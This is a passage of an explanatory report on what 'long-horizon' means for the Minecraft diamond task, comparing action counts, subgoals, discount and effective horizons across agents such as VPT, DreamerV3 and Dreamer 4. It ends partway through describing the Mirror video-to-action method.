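# How long is the horizon of a Minecraft task? Action counts, subgoals and planning depth

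## The diamond task and the different meanings of horizon

Minecraft is a video game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks, each about a metre across. A player breaks blocks, collects the materials they yield and combines these into tools and buildings. The game generates a different landscape for each world, so a route learned in one is useless in the next. In the diamond task, the best-known challenge that AI researchers have taken from the game, a player starts in a new world with no items and must obtain a diamond. Researchers were invited to build programs that learn to do this in the MineRL competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2021 and provided recordings of human play as training data.

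Researchers commonly call the diamond task "long-horizon". A task's horizon is, loosely, how far its end is from its beginning, and Minecraft papers measure that distance in several ways that give very different numbers.

Researchers still use the diamond task. *Embodied Graph* (2026) uses it as one of two long-horizon tests, with an agent from 2023 as a baseline. In *EviCraft* (2026), the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a diamond in 72% of runs when it had to rely on what it could perceive in the game, and several smaller models did so in 32% to 40%. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a group of agents that went much further and finished the game, which means killing a monster called the Ender Dragon.

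### From an empty inventory to a diamond

A player cannot simply dig down and pick up a diamond, because the ore yields nothing to a bare hand or a weak tool. The player has to climb a ladder of tools first. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, divide the climb into twelve items:

1. Log. The player holds the mouse button down against a tree trunk until a block of wood breaks off. Wood goes into every tool on the list.
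2. Planks. One log makes four planks, in a small crafting grid on the inventory screen.
3. Stick. Two planks make four sticks, which serve as tool handles.
4. Crafting table. Four planks make a table with a larger grid. Pickaxes and furnaces do not fit in the small one.
5. Wooden pickaxe. This takes three planks and two sticks. Stone broken by hand leaves nothing to collect.
6. Cobblestone. Stone turns into cobblestone when a pickaxe breaks it. The player needs three pieces for the next tool and eight more for the furnace.
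7. Stone pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe destroys iron ore without yielding any, so the player has to replace it.
8. Iron ore. The player needs three pieces. Iron lies underground but is common, and caves often expose it.
9. Furnace. Eight pieces of cobblestone make one. Raw ore is no use for toolmaking until a furnace has smelted it.
10. Iron ingot. The furnace burns wood or coal and turns each piece of ore into an ingot.
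11. Iron pickaxe. Three ingots and two sticks make the first tool on the list that can extract a diamond.
12. Diamond. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, where lava and hostile creatures are common.

Some steps can be done out of the numbered order. A player can build the furnace before finding any iron, and can make the crafting table before the sticks. But the player has to make each pickaxe before the next better one, unless they find a tool or some iron in a chest. A player can also lose progress by dying, because they drop everything they are carrying and reappear near the starting point.

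### How an agent learns to play

Here, an agent is a program that plays the game. Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, and each update is called a tick. At each tick, an agent that plays as people do receives the screen image and chooses a low-level action, which consists of the state of the keys and the mouse movement. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network.

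There are two main ways to train a policy. Behavioural cloning trains the network on recordings of human play to predict the player's next action from what the player had seen so far. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward when it does something the designers want, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. A reward for an intermediate item, such as the wooden pickaxe, is called a milestone reward.

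An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start until the game resets, and its length is the number of steps the agent takes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues' agent, DreamerV3, played episodes of up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, which ended early if it died.

Most reinforcement learning also makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Training then aims at the largest expected value of

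r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.997, the value in DreamerV3, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its face value.

### Three agents

Much of the argument about horizons in Minecraft rests on three agents, which learned in quite different ways.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained the VPT agent by behavioural cloning on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. A second network had first inferred which keys and mouse movements went with each frame. They then improved the agent by reinforcement learning with milestone rewards. VPT saw only the screen and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, down to dragging items around the crafting menu. It was the first agent to craft diamond tools, which takes one more step than obtaining a diamond.

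DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learned from its own play, without human recordings. It received a reward of +1 the first time it obtained each of the twelve items in an episode. From that experience it built a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action, and it trained its policy on sequences that the world model generated. Its controls were easier than VPT's, since it could craft an item with a single command, and it received a count of its inventory along with the picture. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, presents it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human data or a curriculum (a planned series of training tasks).

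Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI's paid contractors had recorded for the VPT project, then practised inside that model by reinforcement learning. It played the real game only when the researchers tested it. Like VPT, it worked from the screen with mouse and keyboard.

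### One achievement, several lengths

Published accounts differ on the size of the task. In the Dreamer 4 paper, Hafner and colleagues say it takes an experienced human player 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 a second. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* gives 20 to 30 minutes for experts and longer for novices. DreamerV3's rewards divide the task into 12 items, while *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides it into ten, leaving out the planks and the sticks.

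The meaning of "action" also varies. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that a diamond sword requires "a long sequence of prerequisite actions" and lists five: mining wood, crafting a crafting table, mining stone, smelting iron and finding diamonds. An action in this sense can be a trip underground that lasts several minutes, whereas each action in the count of 24,000 lasts a twentieth of a second.

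These counts are all valid, but they use units of different sizes, and the number of actions per item varies widely. Twelve items in 24,000 actions is an average of 2,000 actions per item. But Baker and colleagues report that a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions once the player is facing the tree, while human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making the iron pickaxe.

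The coarser units are closer to how people think about the game. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, start from the observation that people break a long task into subgoals and complete them in turn. Their example is a Minecraft player who connects obtaining iron with two earlier steps, finding the ore and breaking it. A subgoal here is an intermediate result that a plan names as one step. Counted in subgoals, the diamond task has about a dozen steps, most of which any guide to the game explains.

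The choice of unit matters because people draw conclusions from it. The *Nature* paper on DreamerV3 describes the diamond task as one that "requires exploring farsighted strategies", and the Dreamer 4 paper takes success at it as a sign that the agent has learned long-horizon strategies. Readers could easily go on to infer that training of this kind produces agents that pursue distant goals, which are a particular concern for people who worry about advanced AI. Whether Minecraft supports that broader claim depends on which kind of length the agents have mastered. An agent could choose 24,000 actions in a row while responding each time only to what is in front of it. Counting the lines of a twelve-line recipe has a different problem, because the recipe leaves out the steps needed to carry out a line such as "find a diamond".

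### Which "effective horizon"

"Horizon" also has several technical meanings, which adds to the confusion. Hafner and colleagues list an "imagination horizon" of 15 steps and a "discount horizon" of 333 steps among DreamerV3's settings. The first is how far ahead the world model predicts when it generates a sequence for training. The second is 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards keep substantial weight. At 20 steps a second, these horizons last three quarters of a second and about 17 seconds, while the agent's episodes last up to half an hour. Theorists would also call the length of the episode the horizon.

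"Effective horizon" is the easiest of these phrases to misread. Many texts on reinforcement learning use it for 1/(1−γ), which is called the discount horizon in DreamerV3's settings. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses it for a measure of how much trial and error an agent needs to find the best action. From here on, this report uses "effective horizon" only in that paper's sense and calls 1/(1−γ) the discount horizon.

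Their definition starts from a deliberately simple learning procedure. Suppose that A different actions are available at each step and that an episode lasts T steps. At the first step, the procedure tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, of which there are Aᵏ. After each sequence it plays out the rest of the episode at random, and it does this m times to get an average total reward. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence, moves on one step and starts again. Each sequence costs m episodes of T steps, and there are T steps at which to choose, so the whole procedure takes

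T² × Aᵏ × m

steps of play. Since m is the same as A raised to the power log_A m, the total is also T² × Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the procedure finds a best policy at least half the time.

H is not a distance in time, because two problems can have the same H even if one requires looking four times as far ahead. Suppose there are ten possible actions. If looking one step ahead is enough, but only with 1,000 random continuations for each action, then H = 1 + 3 = 4. If the procedure has to search four steps ahead but needs only one random continuation of each sequence, H is also 4. The two problems take about the same effort to solve.

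Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish the effective horizon, H, from the "effective planning window" of earlier work, which is how many steps ahead an agent must count rewards to choose well. Suppose a game gives a point for each correct action. If all the points arrive at the end, the planning window is the whole episode, but H stays small because random continuations run to the end and collect the points anyway. Computing H exactly requires a complete table of the game's states, and the theory covers only games without chance events, so H for the diamond task can be reasoned about but not looked up.

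The measures that follow each capture something that people have meant by the length of a task.

| Measure | Unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level actions | ticks | For how many ticks must the agent supply keys and mouse movement? |
| Effective horizon | the exponent H | How much trial and error does it take to find the best action? |
| Discount horizon | steps | How far ahead do rewards keep substantial weight in training? |
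| Subgoals | intermediate results | Into how many named steps does a plan divide the task? |
| Planning depth | future choices | How many future choices must the agent consider together to choose well now? |
| Context length | frames or seconds | How much recent experience can the model take in when it chooses an action? |
| Reliability | share of episodes | How often does an attempt succeed? |
| Human time | minutes | How long does a person of stated skill need for the same task? |

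## How the count of 24,000 actions arises and what changes it

The figure comes from a clock. Twenty minutes contain 1,200 seconds, and the mouse-and-keyboard agents choose one low-level action per tick:

20 minutes × 60 seconds × 20 ticks = 24,000 actions.

Any 20 minutes of play produces 24,000 actions, whether the player is looking for diamonds, fishing, or out of the room, because doing nothing counts as an action. Baker and colleagues found that "no key pressed, mouse still" is the most common action in human play, at 35% of the total. People wait for something in the game to finish, pause between movements, or step away. If the same share holds on the way to a diamond, about 8,400 of the 24,000 actions are empty. The researchers removed such actions from VPT's training data because early versions of the agent copied them too much, often spending more than 95% of the time doing nothing.

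### What the human players did

To find out how long people take, Baker and colleagues asked their contractors to start in a new world with nothing and make a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. They then calculated the median time to get each item.

| Item | Median time | Median actions |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
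| Diamond pickaxe | over 20 minutes | over 24,000 |

Apart from rounding, the two columns give the same measurement in different units. The actions are unevenly distributed across the items. A player with a stone pickaxe has obtained seven of the twelve items on the way to a diamond but has used less than 12% of the 24,000 actions. Most of the remaining actions go toward finding iron and diamonds underground.

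The last row gives only a lower bound for the median. Contractors made the pickaxe in fewer than half of their 20-minute attempts, so the median attempt was unfinished when time ran out, and the data cannot show how much longer it would have taken. The pickaxe also requires three diamonds, whereas the 24,000 actions that Hafner and colleagues give in the Dreamer 4 paper is an average for obtaining one. Both figures can be true because they are different statistics for different achievements.

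*Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports on human players who appear much faster than the VPT contractors. They averaged 745 seconds, or a little over 12 minutes, on a group of diamond tasks and succeeded in 17% of attempts. That average presumably leaves out failures, which have no finishing time, whereas the contractors' median counts every failure as longer than 20 minutes. The action count for a diamond task therefore depends heavily on how failed attempts are treated.

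The step counts in *Optimus-1* also seem to be mostly converted from seconds. For the wood and stone tasks, the human step counts equal the seconds multiplied by 20. The iron count is exactly 3,000 steps lower than this conversion gives and the gold count exactly 2,000 higher, and both look like misprints. For the diamond group, 745 seconds should give about 14,900 steps, but the published number is 16,238.

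The figure of 24,000 actions is a rough estimate for human players, and the agents' attempts had different limits. VPT's attempts at the diamond pickaxe lasted 10 minutes, or 12,000 actions, so its successes took at most half the number usually quoted for the task. Dreamer 4 had an hour, or 72,000 actions, to find a diamond.

### Recounting the same twenty minutes

If an agent chooses an action only five times a second and the game repeats each one for four ticks, the same 20 minutes contain 1,200 × 5 = 6,000 choices instead of 24,000. This technique is called action repeat or frame skip. At 60 choices a second, the total is 72,000. The player could walk the same route, dig the same shaft and pick up the same diamond in all three cases.

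Sixty actions a second is a plausible rate. Baker and colleagues explain that the world in the ordinary game updates 20 times a second, while the player's screen typically refreshes 60 to 100 times. They altered the game so that the two update together. Counting one action per displayed frame of ordinary play would give a figure three to five times as large, and would be about as natural.

Researchers routinely use action repeat in other games. Hafner and colleagues held each of DreamerV3's choices for four frames in Atari console games but used no repeat in Minecraft. One of their tests, Atari 100k, is named for its 100,000 choices, which amount to 400,000 frames, or two hours of play. A reader who compares "steps" in Atari with "steps" in Minecraft may therefore be off by a factor of four, apart from any differences between the games.

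When a player holds down a key or mouse button, it is unclear whether the repeated identical actions should count separately. For example, a person breaks off a log by holding down the mouse button for three seconds, which amounts to 60 actions. The example below counts a short stretch of play first in ticks and then by the moments when the chosen keys or mouse movement change. Only the 60 comes from Baker and colleagues; the other durations are illustrative.

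| What the player does | Ticks | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns towards a tree | 8 | 1 |
| Walks up to it | 20 | 1 |
| Holds attack until the log breaks off | 60 | 1 |
| Steps forward to pick up the log | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 4 |

The second count is smaller by a factor of 24. That factor doesn't apply to the whole diamond task, so we can't reduce its 24,000 actions to 1,000. Other parts of the game involve much more frequent changes. Crafting, for example, takes a series of clicks and drags in the menus. Mouse movement also adds changes. VPT's controls sort it into 11 sizes along each axis, so a turn that speeds up and then slows down passes through several sizes and counts as several changes. With coarser sizes, the same turn would count as one.

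Holding down a key is also harder for a neural network than for a person. A policy that chooses an action at every tick has to choose "attack" 60 times in a row to break the block, and the damage resets if it briefly switches to another key. If it picks "attack" with 99% probability at each tick, it gets through all 60 with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Counting only key changes hides this difficulty, while counting every tick makes one simple intention look like 60 separate problems.

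### What researchers change

Hafner and colleagues dealt with the problem in DreamerV3 by setting the game's break speed multiplier to 100. If the multiplier applies literally, breaking a log takes one tick instead of 60. They explain that some blocks require holding the same key for hundreds of steps, which a policy that chooses actions partly at random will almost never do while it is still exploring. They mention agents that learn how long to repeat an action as a possible solution for later work.

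DreamerV3 picks one of 25 simplified commands at each step. Besides crafting, these cover walking, turning, attacking, jumping, placing items, smelting and equipping a tool. The jump command has a little action repeat built in, holding its key for 200 milliseconds, or four ticks, because a press of one tick does not produce a jump.

As a result, a DreamerV3 step and a VPT step last equally long but do different amounts of work. The number of options at each step also differs greatly, which an action count doesn't show. DreamerV3 has 25 commands, while Baker and colleagues counted about 520,000 possible combinations of keys and mouse movement for a single VPT tick, after ruling out those that make no sense, such as walking forward and backward at once.

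Another approach leaves the game unchanged and has the model decide less often. *KPHarness* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a network that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs control signals. Each call to the model produces four successive actions of 50 milliseconds each. The four can differ, which makes this more flexible than action repeat, but the model does not see the screen again until all four are over. An attempt at a task allows up to 100 decisions, or 400 actions over 20 seconds of play.

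Chen and colleagues also call these tasks "long-horizon", meaning that each choice depends on the outcome of earlier ones. For example, an agent has to find a target, approach it, aim, check its progress and recover from mistakes. This use of the term is reasonable, but their longest attempt lasts 20 seconds, compared with the 20 minutes behind the figure of 24,000. The tasks are still hard, and in the main test the model on its own completed 39 of 149 within the limit.

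Some agents choose how long each action lasts. CrossHA, the agent in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, switches during a task between giving raw mouse and keyboard actions, naming a movement, and indicating a target in the picture. Separate controllers carry out the higher-level commands. The last stage of training also applies a small penalty for every token, or piece of text, that the model writes, which encourages it to use compact commands where they work. The number of actions it takes therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty the researchers set.

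| Agent | What one choice sets | Ticks per choice | Choices in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, Dreamer 4 | Keys and mouse movement | 1 | 24,000 |
| DreamerV3 | One of 25 commands, some of which craft or smelt an item | 1 | 24,000, in a game with faster block breaking |
| KPHarness | Four successive sets of keys and mouse movement | 4 | 6,000 |
| CrossHA | Raw controls or a higher-level command | Varies | Depends on the commands it picks |

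### Why shorter steps can make learning harder

The step length also affects how well an agent learns. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization*, showed that a widely used family of methods performs worse as steps get shorter, even though an agent that can react sooner ought to do at least as well as a slower one, since it can always repeat its last action.

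Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from s onward. The agent takes the available action with the highest Q-value, so the differences between Q-values must be large enough to distinguish.

Now let each step last δ seconds and compare two actions, a and b. While the step lasts, they earn rewards that differ by an amount roughly proportional to δ. They also leave the agent in slightly different situations, and that gap is roughly proportional to δ as well. So

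Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ δ × c,

where c depends on the situation and the two actions but not on the length of the step. As δ approaches zero, the difference disappears and every Q(s, a) approaches V(s). The network's estimation errors have no reason to shrink at the same rate. With short enough steps, the errors are larger than the differences, and the agent's ranking of its actions is mostly noise.

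Suppose an agent walking towards a diamond takes one step in the wrong direction and has to undo it, which delays the diamond by two steps. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 per tick, this lowers the value of the diamond by about 0.6% if each step lasts one tick, and by about 2.4% if each lasts four. At 60 steps a second, the loss is only 0.2%, with the discount factor rescaled so that a second of delay lowers the value by the same proportion as before. Shorter steps give the agent a much fainter signal to learn from. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier found that standard Q-learning deteriorates even with this rescaling, while their own algorithm, designed for very short steps, held up much better.

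Minecraft fits this theory only in part. The argument depends on brief actions having small effects, which is true of walking and turning but not of everything in the game. An agent that releases the attack key on the last tick before a log breaks has to start again, and the 60-tick delay reduces the diamond's value by about 16%. One step into lava can destroy everything the agent is carrying. VPT and the Dreamer agents also learn by methods other than Q-learning. Still, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier expect their observations to apply wherever value builds up from many small actions, which fairly describes most of a diamond run.

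If they are right, a higher action count can reflect a harder learning problem even though the goal is no further away. The difficulty comes from dividing time into shorter steps, and researchers can remove much of it with action repeat.

### The case for counting every tick

There are good reasons to count frames. Earlier Minecraft agents used lower frame rates and ready-made commands for crafting and attacking. Baker and colleagues deliberately avoided both so that the agent's controls would match those in the videos it learned from, contractors could play the game as it is, and nobody would have to design a special interface by hand.

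The last reason is the most important. Every shortcut relies on someone's knowledge of which actions matter. DreamerV3's commands cover only some of Minecraft's 379 crafting recipes, because Hafner and colleagues chose the commands for the diamond task. An agent with a mouse and keyboard has no such hints. It can in principle make anything a player can, but it has to find the right squares in the crafting menu itself.

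Ordinary controls also let researchers compare agents with people and with one another. For instance, an action count for VPT means the same thing as one for Dreamer 4. The match with human play is close but not perfect, because VPT cannot type into the recipe book's search bar, and the modified game can run slower than real time, so the network does not have to act as quickly as a person does.

Precise control over thousands of ticks is an achievement regardless of what it shows about planning. Baker and colleagues report that agents before VPT obtained diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts, always with simplified controls. With the full controls, an agent that started without any human data never learned to collect even logs reliably, more because it was unlikely to find a log by playing randomly than because the task was long.

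The experiments with CrossHA suggest that fine control helps more with crafting than with mining. Its developers also trained versions that used only one kind of action. On crafting tasks from the training set, the version with raw mouse and keyboard control succeeded 96% of the time and the version with movement commands 63%. On mining tasks, raw control succeeded 65% of the time and movement commands 79%. The pattern was the same on tasks outside the training set, where raw control led by 70% to 49% at crafting and trailed by 29% to 42% at mining. These are averages, and results varied a lot between tasks, but the pattern makes sense. Dragging an item into the right square takes a different movement from one moment to the next, while digging mostly repeats the same one, though a minute of either adds 1,200 actions to the count.

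## How hard the first reward is to find by trial and error

A count of ticks does measure one real difficulty. Reinforcement learning can improve an agent only after the agent has received some reward, and an untrained agent has to stumble on the first one by playing at random. Baker and colleagues worked out how likely that is for a log, the first item on the ladder. Suppose the agent is already facing a tree, and at each tick it presses the attack key with probability 1/2. The log takes 60 ticks of unbroken attack, so the chance that the next 60 ticks will produce one is

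(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹,

or about one in a billion billion.

More time doesn't help much. If the agent spent a whole ten-minute episode facing the tree, the chance of 60 attacks in a row somewhere in those 12,000 ticks would be about 1 in 190 trillion. Baker and colleagues' reinforcement learning ran for about 1.3 million such episodes, over which a coin-tossing agent would have only about a 1 in 150 million chance of getting a single log. A coin toss is a crude model of an untrained network, and it overstates the chance in one way by ignoring the random mouse movements that would turn the agent away from the trunk.

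The experiment largely matched the calculation. The agent that started without human data never learned to collect logs reliably and earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which break much faster than trunks and occasionally drop a stick.

In this case, a higher action count means a harder problem, because all 60 actions have to be right and the game gives nothing for the first 59. Each extra tick of attack halves the chance of success. But most of the 24,000 actions in a diamond run don't have to be exactly right. A player can walk around a tree on either side, or dig a tunnel two blocks further over, and still reach the same iron. A measure of how hard a reward is to find therefore has to account for how many ways there are to reach it.

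### How GORP defines the effective horizon

The effective horizon, H, is such a measure. It is based on the simple learning procedure from the first section, called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each of the T steps in an episode, GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions m times, acting at random after each try until the episode ends. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence, so its final policy is a fixed list of actions.

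Laidlaw and colleagues let k vary. For each k, m_k is the smallest m with which GORP finds a best possible policy at least half the time, or infinity if no m is large enough. With A available actions,

H_k = k + log_A m_k, and H = min over k of H_k.

The logarithm converts repeated tries into the same unit as steps of search. Trying each sequence A times takes as much play as searching one step deeper, so it adds 1 to H_k. H is the minimum over k, so it reflects the combination of tries and depth that needs the least play. GORP then needs T² × Aᴴ steps of play, while an algorithm that knows nothing about a game may have to try about half of all possible action sequences, which takes T × Aᵀ/2 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues call H the effective horizon because it replaces T in the exponent.

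The episode length T also matters, but much less than H. Doubling T while H stays the same makes learning take four times as long. Adding 1 to H multiplies the learning time by A, which is 25 for an agent with DreamerV3's commands.

### Three games of the same length

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate H with games that differ only in how they give out rewards. The numbers below are for versions of their examples with two actions and 20 steps, in which one sequence of actions is correct.

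| Reward | H | Steps of play GORP needs |
|---|---|---|
| One point at the end, only for the complete correct sequence | about 20 | about 400 million |
| One point for each correct action until the first mistake | 1 | 800 |
| The same points, all paid at the end | 1 | 800 |

In the first game, an agent that begins with the correct action and then plays at random will complete the sequence on average once in 2¹⁹ tries, or about once in 524,000. Until then, neither first action leads to a reward, so the agent can't tell which is correct. Collecting the log has the same structure, but takes 60 steps instead of 20.

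In the second game, a correct first action earns at least one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Trying each action once is enough to tell them apart, so k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1.

Delaying the points until the end of the game makes no difference to GORP, because its random continuations still collect them. H would still be 1 if the game lasted 24,000 steps and the reward for the first action arrived 20 minutes later. Only the effective planning window, which is how many steps ahead an agent must count rewards, would grow.

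H measures the difficulty of learning rather than planning depth, so it can be small when the reward is far away or large when the reward is close, as with the log, which is only three seconds away.

Another of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples adds a smaller, immediate reward to the first game. The wrong first action now earns three quarters of a point immediately, after which nothing more can be earned. The correct first action can still lead to a full point, but random play afterwards reaches it so rarely that the average reward is close to zero. GORP therefore takes the three quarters of a point, and more random tries only make this wrong choice more certain. It has to search all 20 steps to find that waiting is better. H is now 20, about the same as in the first game, where GORP could have succeeded with k = 1 and a huge number of random tries. H alone therefore doesn't show whether a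 game requires the agent to pass up a smaller reward for a larger one later.

For a real game, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate H from the averages that random play produces. With k = 1, the number of tries needed is at most about

Q × V* / Δ²,

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here Q is the average total reward after an action if the agent then plays at random, V* is the highest total it could get, and Δ is the gap between the best action's average and the next best. The calculation uses the point in the game where this number is largest. A narrow gap is expensive, because halving it quadruples the number of tries.

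They work this out for the opening of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The agent has three actions and makes 50 choices, each held for half a second. H is at most 10.2, against a horizon of 50. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of play, while T² × Aᴴ gives about 180 million. Two standard learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. The estimate from H is still more than 100 times too high, but the worst-case figure is too far off to be useful.

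### Does H predict how real algorithms perform?

Nobody trains serious agents with GORP, so H matters only if it also predicts how other algorithms perform. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with PPO, which repeatedly adjusts a policy towards actions that did better than expected, and DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. They collected 155 small games: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. The games had 3 to 18 actions and lasted 10 to 200 steps. For each game, a program explored every possible state, up to tens of millions, and recorded where every action led.

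PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the games, and DQN did so in 117. The table compares PPO's learning time with three predictions. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of difficulty was exactly right, and 0 means there was no relation.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for a game of that length | 0.24 | a factor of 72 billion |
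| Effective planning window | 0.69 | a factor of 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | a factor of 31 |

The correlation of 0.81 is about as high as the 0.77 between DQN's and PPO's learning times. H also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all for 86% of the games, compared with 63% for the worst-case formula, which was hardly better than always predicting success.

The reason seems to be that many of these games need very little lookahead. In 104 of the 155, an agent could play perfectly by always taking the action that would turn out best if it played at random from then on. PPO solved 80 of those 104 games but only 15 of the other 51.

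The results are weaker for reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, with rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The correlation between the change in learning time predicted by H and the actual change was 0.48 with PPO and 0.35 with DQN. For the planning window, the correlation was lower with PPO, at 0.20, but much higher with DQN, at 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues say that H captures the effect accurately, which seems too strong for DQN. H is still clearly better than the worst-case formula, which doesn't take rewards into account and so predicts no change.

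They also tested PPO on 82 of the games with an initial policy learned from recordings of human players or from similar levels. To calculate H for these agents, they used the initial policy instead of random play to finish each episode. They report that H accurately predicted the change in learning time, while the planning window and the worst-case formula don't depend on how the agent starts. This matters for Minecraft, where the most successful agents had learned from human play before they earned any reward.

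### The log in numbers

In a simplified version of the log task, the agent faces the tree, can only attack or not attack, and has exactly 60 ticks. If p is the chance that its initial policy breaks off the log, H is roughly log₂(1/p). The table shows how H changes with the initial policy. We calculated these values for the simplified case and did not measure them in the game.

| How the agent starts out | Chance of a log, p | log₂(1/p) |
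|---|---|---|
| Attacks with probability 50% at each tick | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 60 |
| Attacks with probability 90% at each tick | 0.2% | 9 |
| Attacks with probability 99% at each tick | 55% | 0.9 |
| Makes one random choice and holds it for 60 ticks | 50% | 1 |

The approximation comes from a result that Laidlaw and colleagues prove for games with a single goal:

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p).

In the proof, p is the lowest chance of success from any point where success is still possible. With two actions and 60 ticks, the bound is about 3 higher than log₂(1/p). The bound can also be far too high, as in one small grid world where it is 8.5 but a more careful calculation puts H below 1.64. H can't be less than 1, because k is at least 1, so the last two rows both describe an easy problem.

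The tree, the log and the three seconds of attacking are the same in every row. An action repeat of 60 ticks reduces the exponent from 60 to 1, but a policy that has learned to hold the key down does just as well with the original controls.

VPT's training followed the second route. After behavioural cloning on web videos, the agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors. One table in about five hours is still frequent enough to learn from, because 1.3 million ten-minute episodes would contain around 40,000 tables even if the agent never improved.

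Agents trained by reinforcement learning from this starting point learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but stalled at smelting the ore. Baker and colleagues think the original policy was too unlikely to smelt an ingot, even when it had all the materials. They got past this by first cloning selected videos of the game's opening minutes. The extra cloning produced no new skills that they could see, but it made the agent use its existing ones more often. It collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. With reinforcement learning from there, agents learned to make a diamond pickaxe. This fits the idea that learning depends on how often the agent succeeds before it has been rewarded, although nobody calculated H for these agents.

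A pretrained agent can also lose that advantage. While VPT was learning to chop trees, its rewards did not reinforce the skills for later items, which it had not yet had a chance to use. Baker and colleagues therefore penalized it for moving too far from the pretrained policy. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The table's p for the wooden pickaxe had probably fallen before the agent was in a position to make one.

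### Why there is no figure for Minecraft

As mentioned in the first section, an exact calculation requires a game without chance events and a complete table of its states, which rules out Minecraft. Each new world has a different landscape, so a list of key presses that worked in one would fail in the next. Laidlaw and colleagues could not build a complete table even for full-length Atari games, so they ran GORP itself on seven of them instead. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more.

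H also leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse what worked in one situation in a similar one. An agent that has learned to break one tree doesn't have to learn from scratch how to break the next. This is a serious omission for Minecraft, where an agent collects many logs from trees whose surroundings are never quite the same.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, removed some of these limits. They define a version of H for games with chance events:

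H̄ = min over k of [k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)].

Δ_k is the smallest gap anywhere in the game between the values of the best and next-best actions, when the agent looks k steps ahead and assumes random play after that. Rewards are scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1. For example, with ten actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, H̄ is 1 + 2 = 3.

Their new algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict how well each action will turn out. It never has to return to the same state, because it can apply what it learned in one state to others. To test it, they made the 155 games unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. GORP solved 26 of these versions, SQIRL 69, DQN 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN had failed. The basic idea therefore seems to hold in games with chance events,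 but calculating the gap exactly still requires a full description of the game.

H is hard to estimate even for very small problems. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) uses randomly generated games with two to four actions and three to six steps, the largest of which has 122 states. It estimates H by simulation, and only for games without chance events, because the others were too difficult. There appears to be no published value of H for any Minecraft task.

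### Using video to guide exploration

VPT made early success more likely by copying human actions. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used human play without knowing which keys the players pressed. Their method, Mirror, combines a video planner with an action model. The planner uses what the agent has seen so far to generate a short video of what a competent player would see next. The action model then predicts which keys and mouse movement would lead from the current picture to the planned one.

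The video planner learned from 2,946 hours of recordings by VPT's contractors. The action model starts with no knowledge of the controls and learns them as follows:

1. The planner generates the next piece of video.
2. The action model guesses the actions that would produce it, and the program adds some random variation.
3. The agent carries out the actions, which often lead somewhere else.
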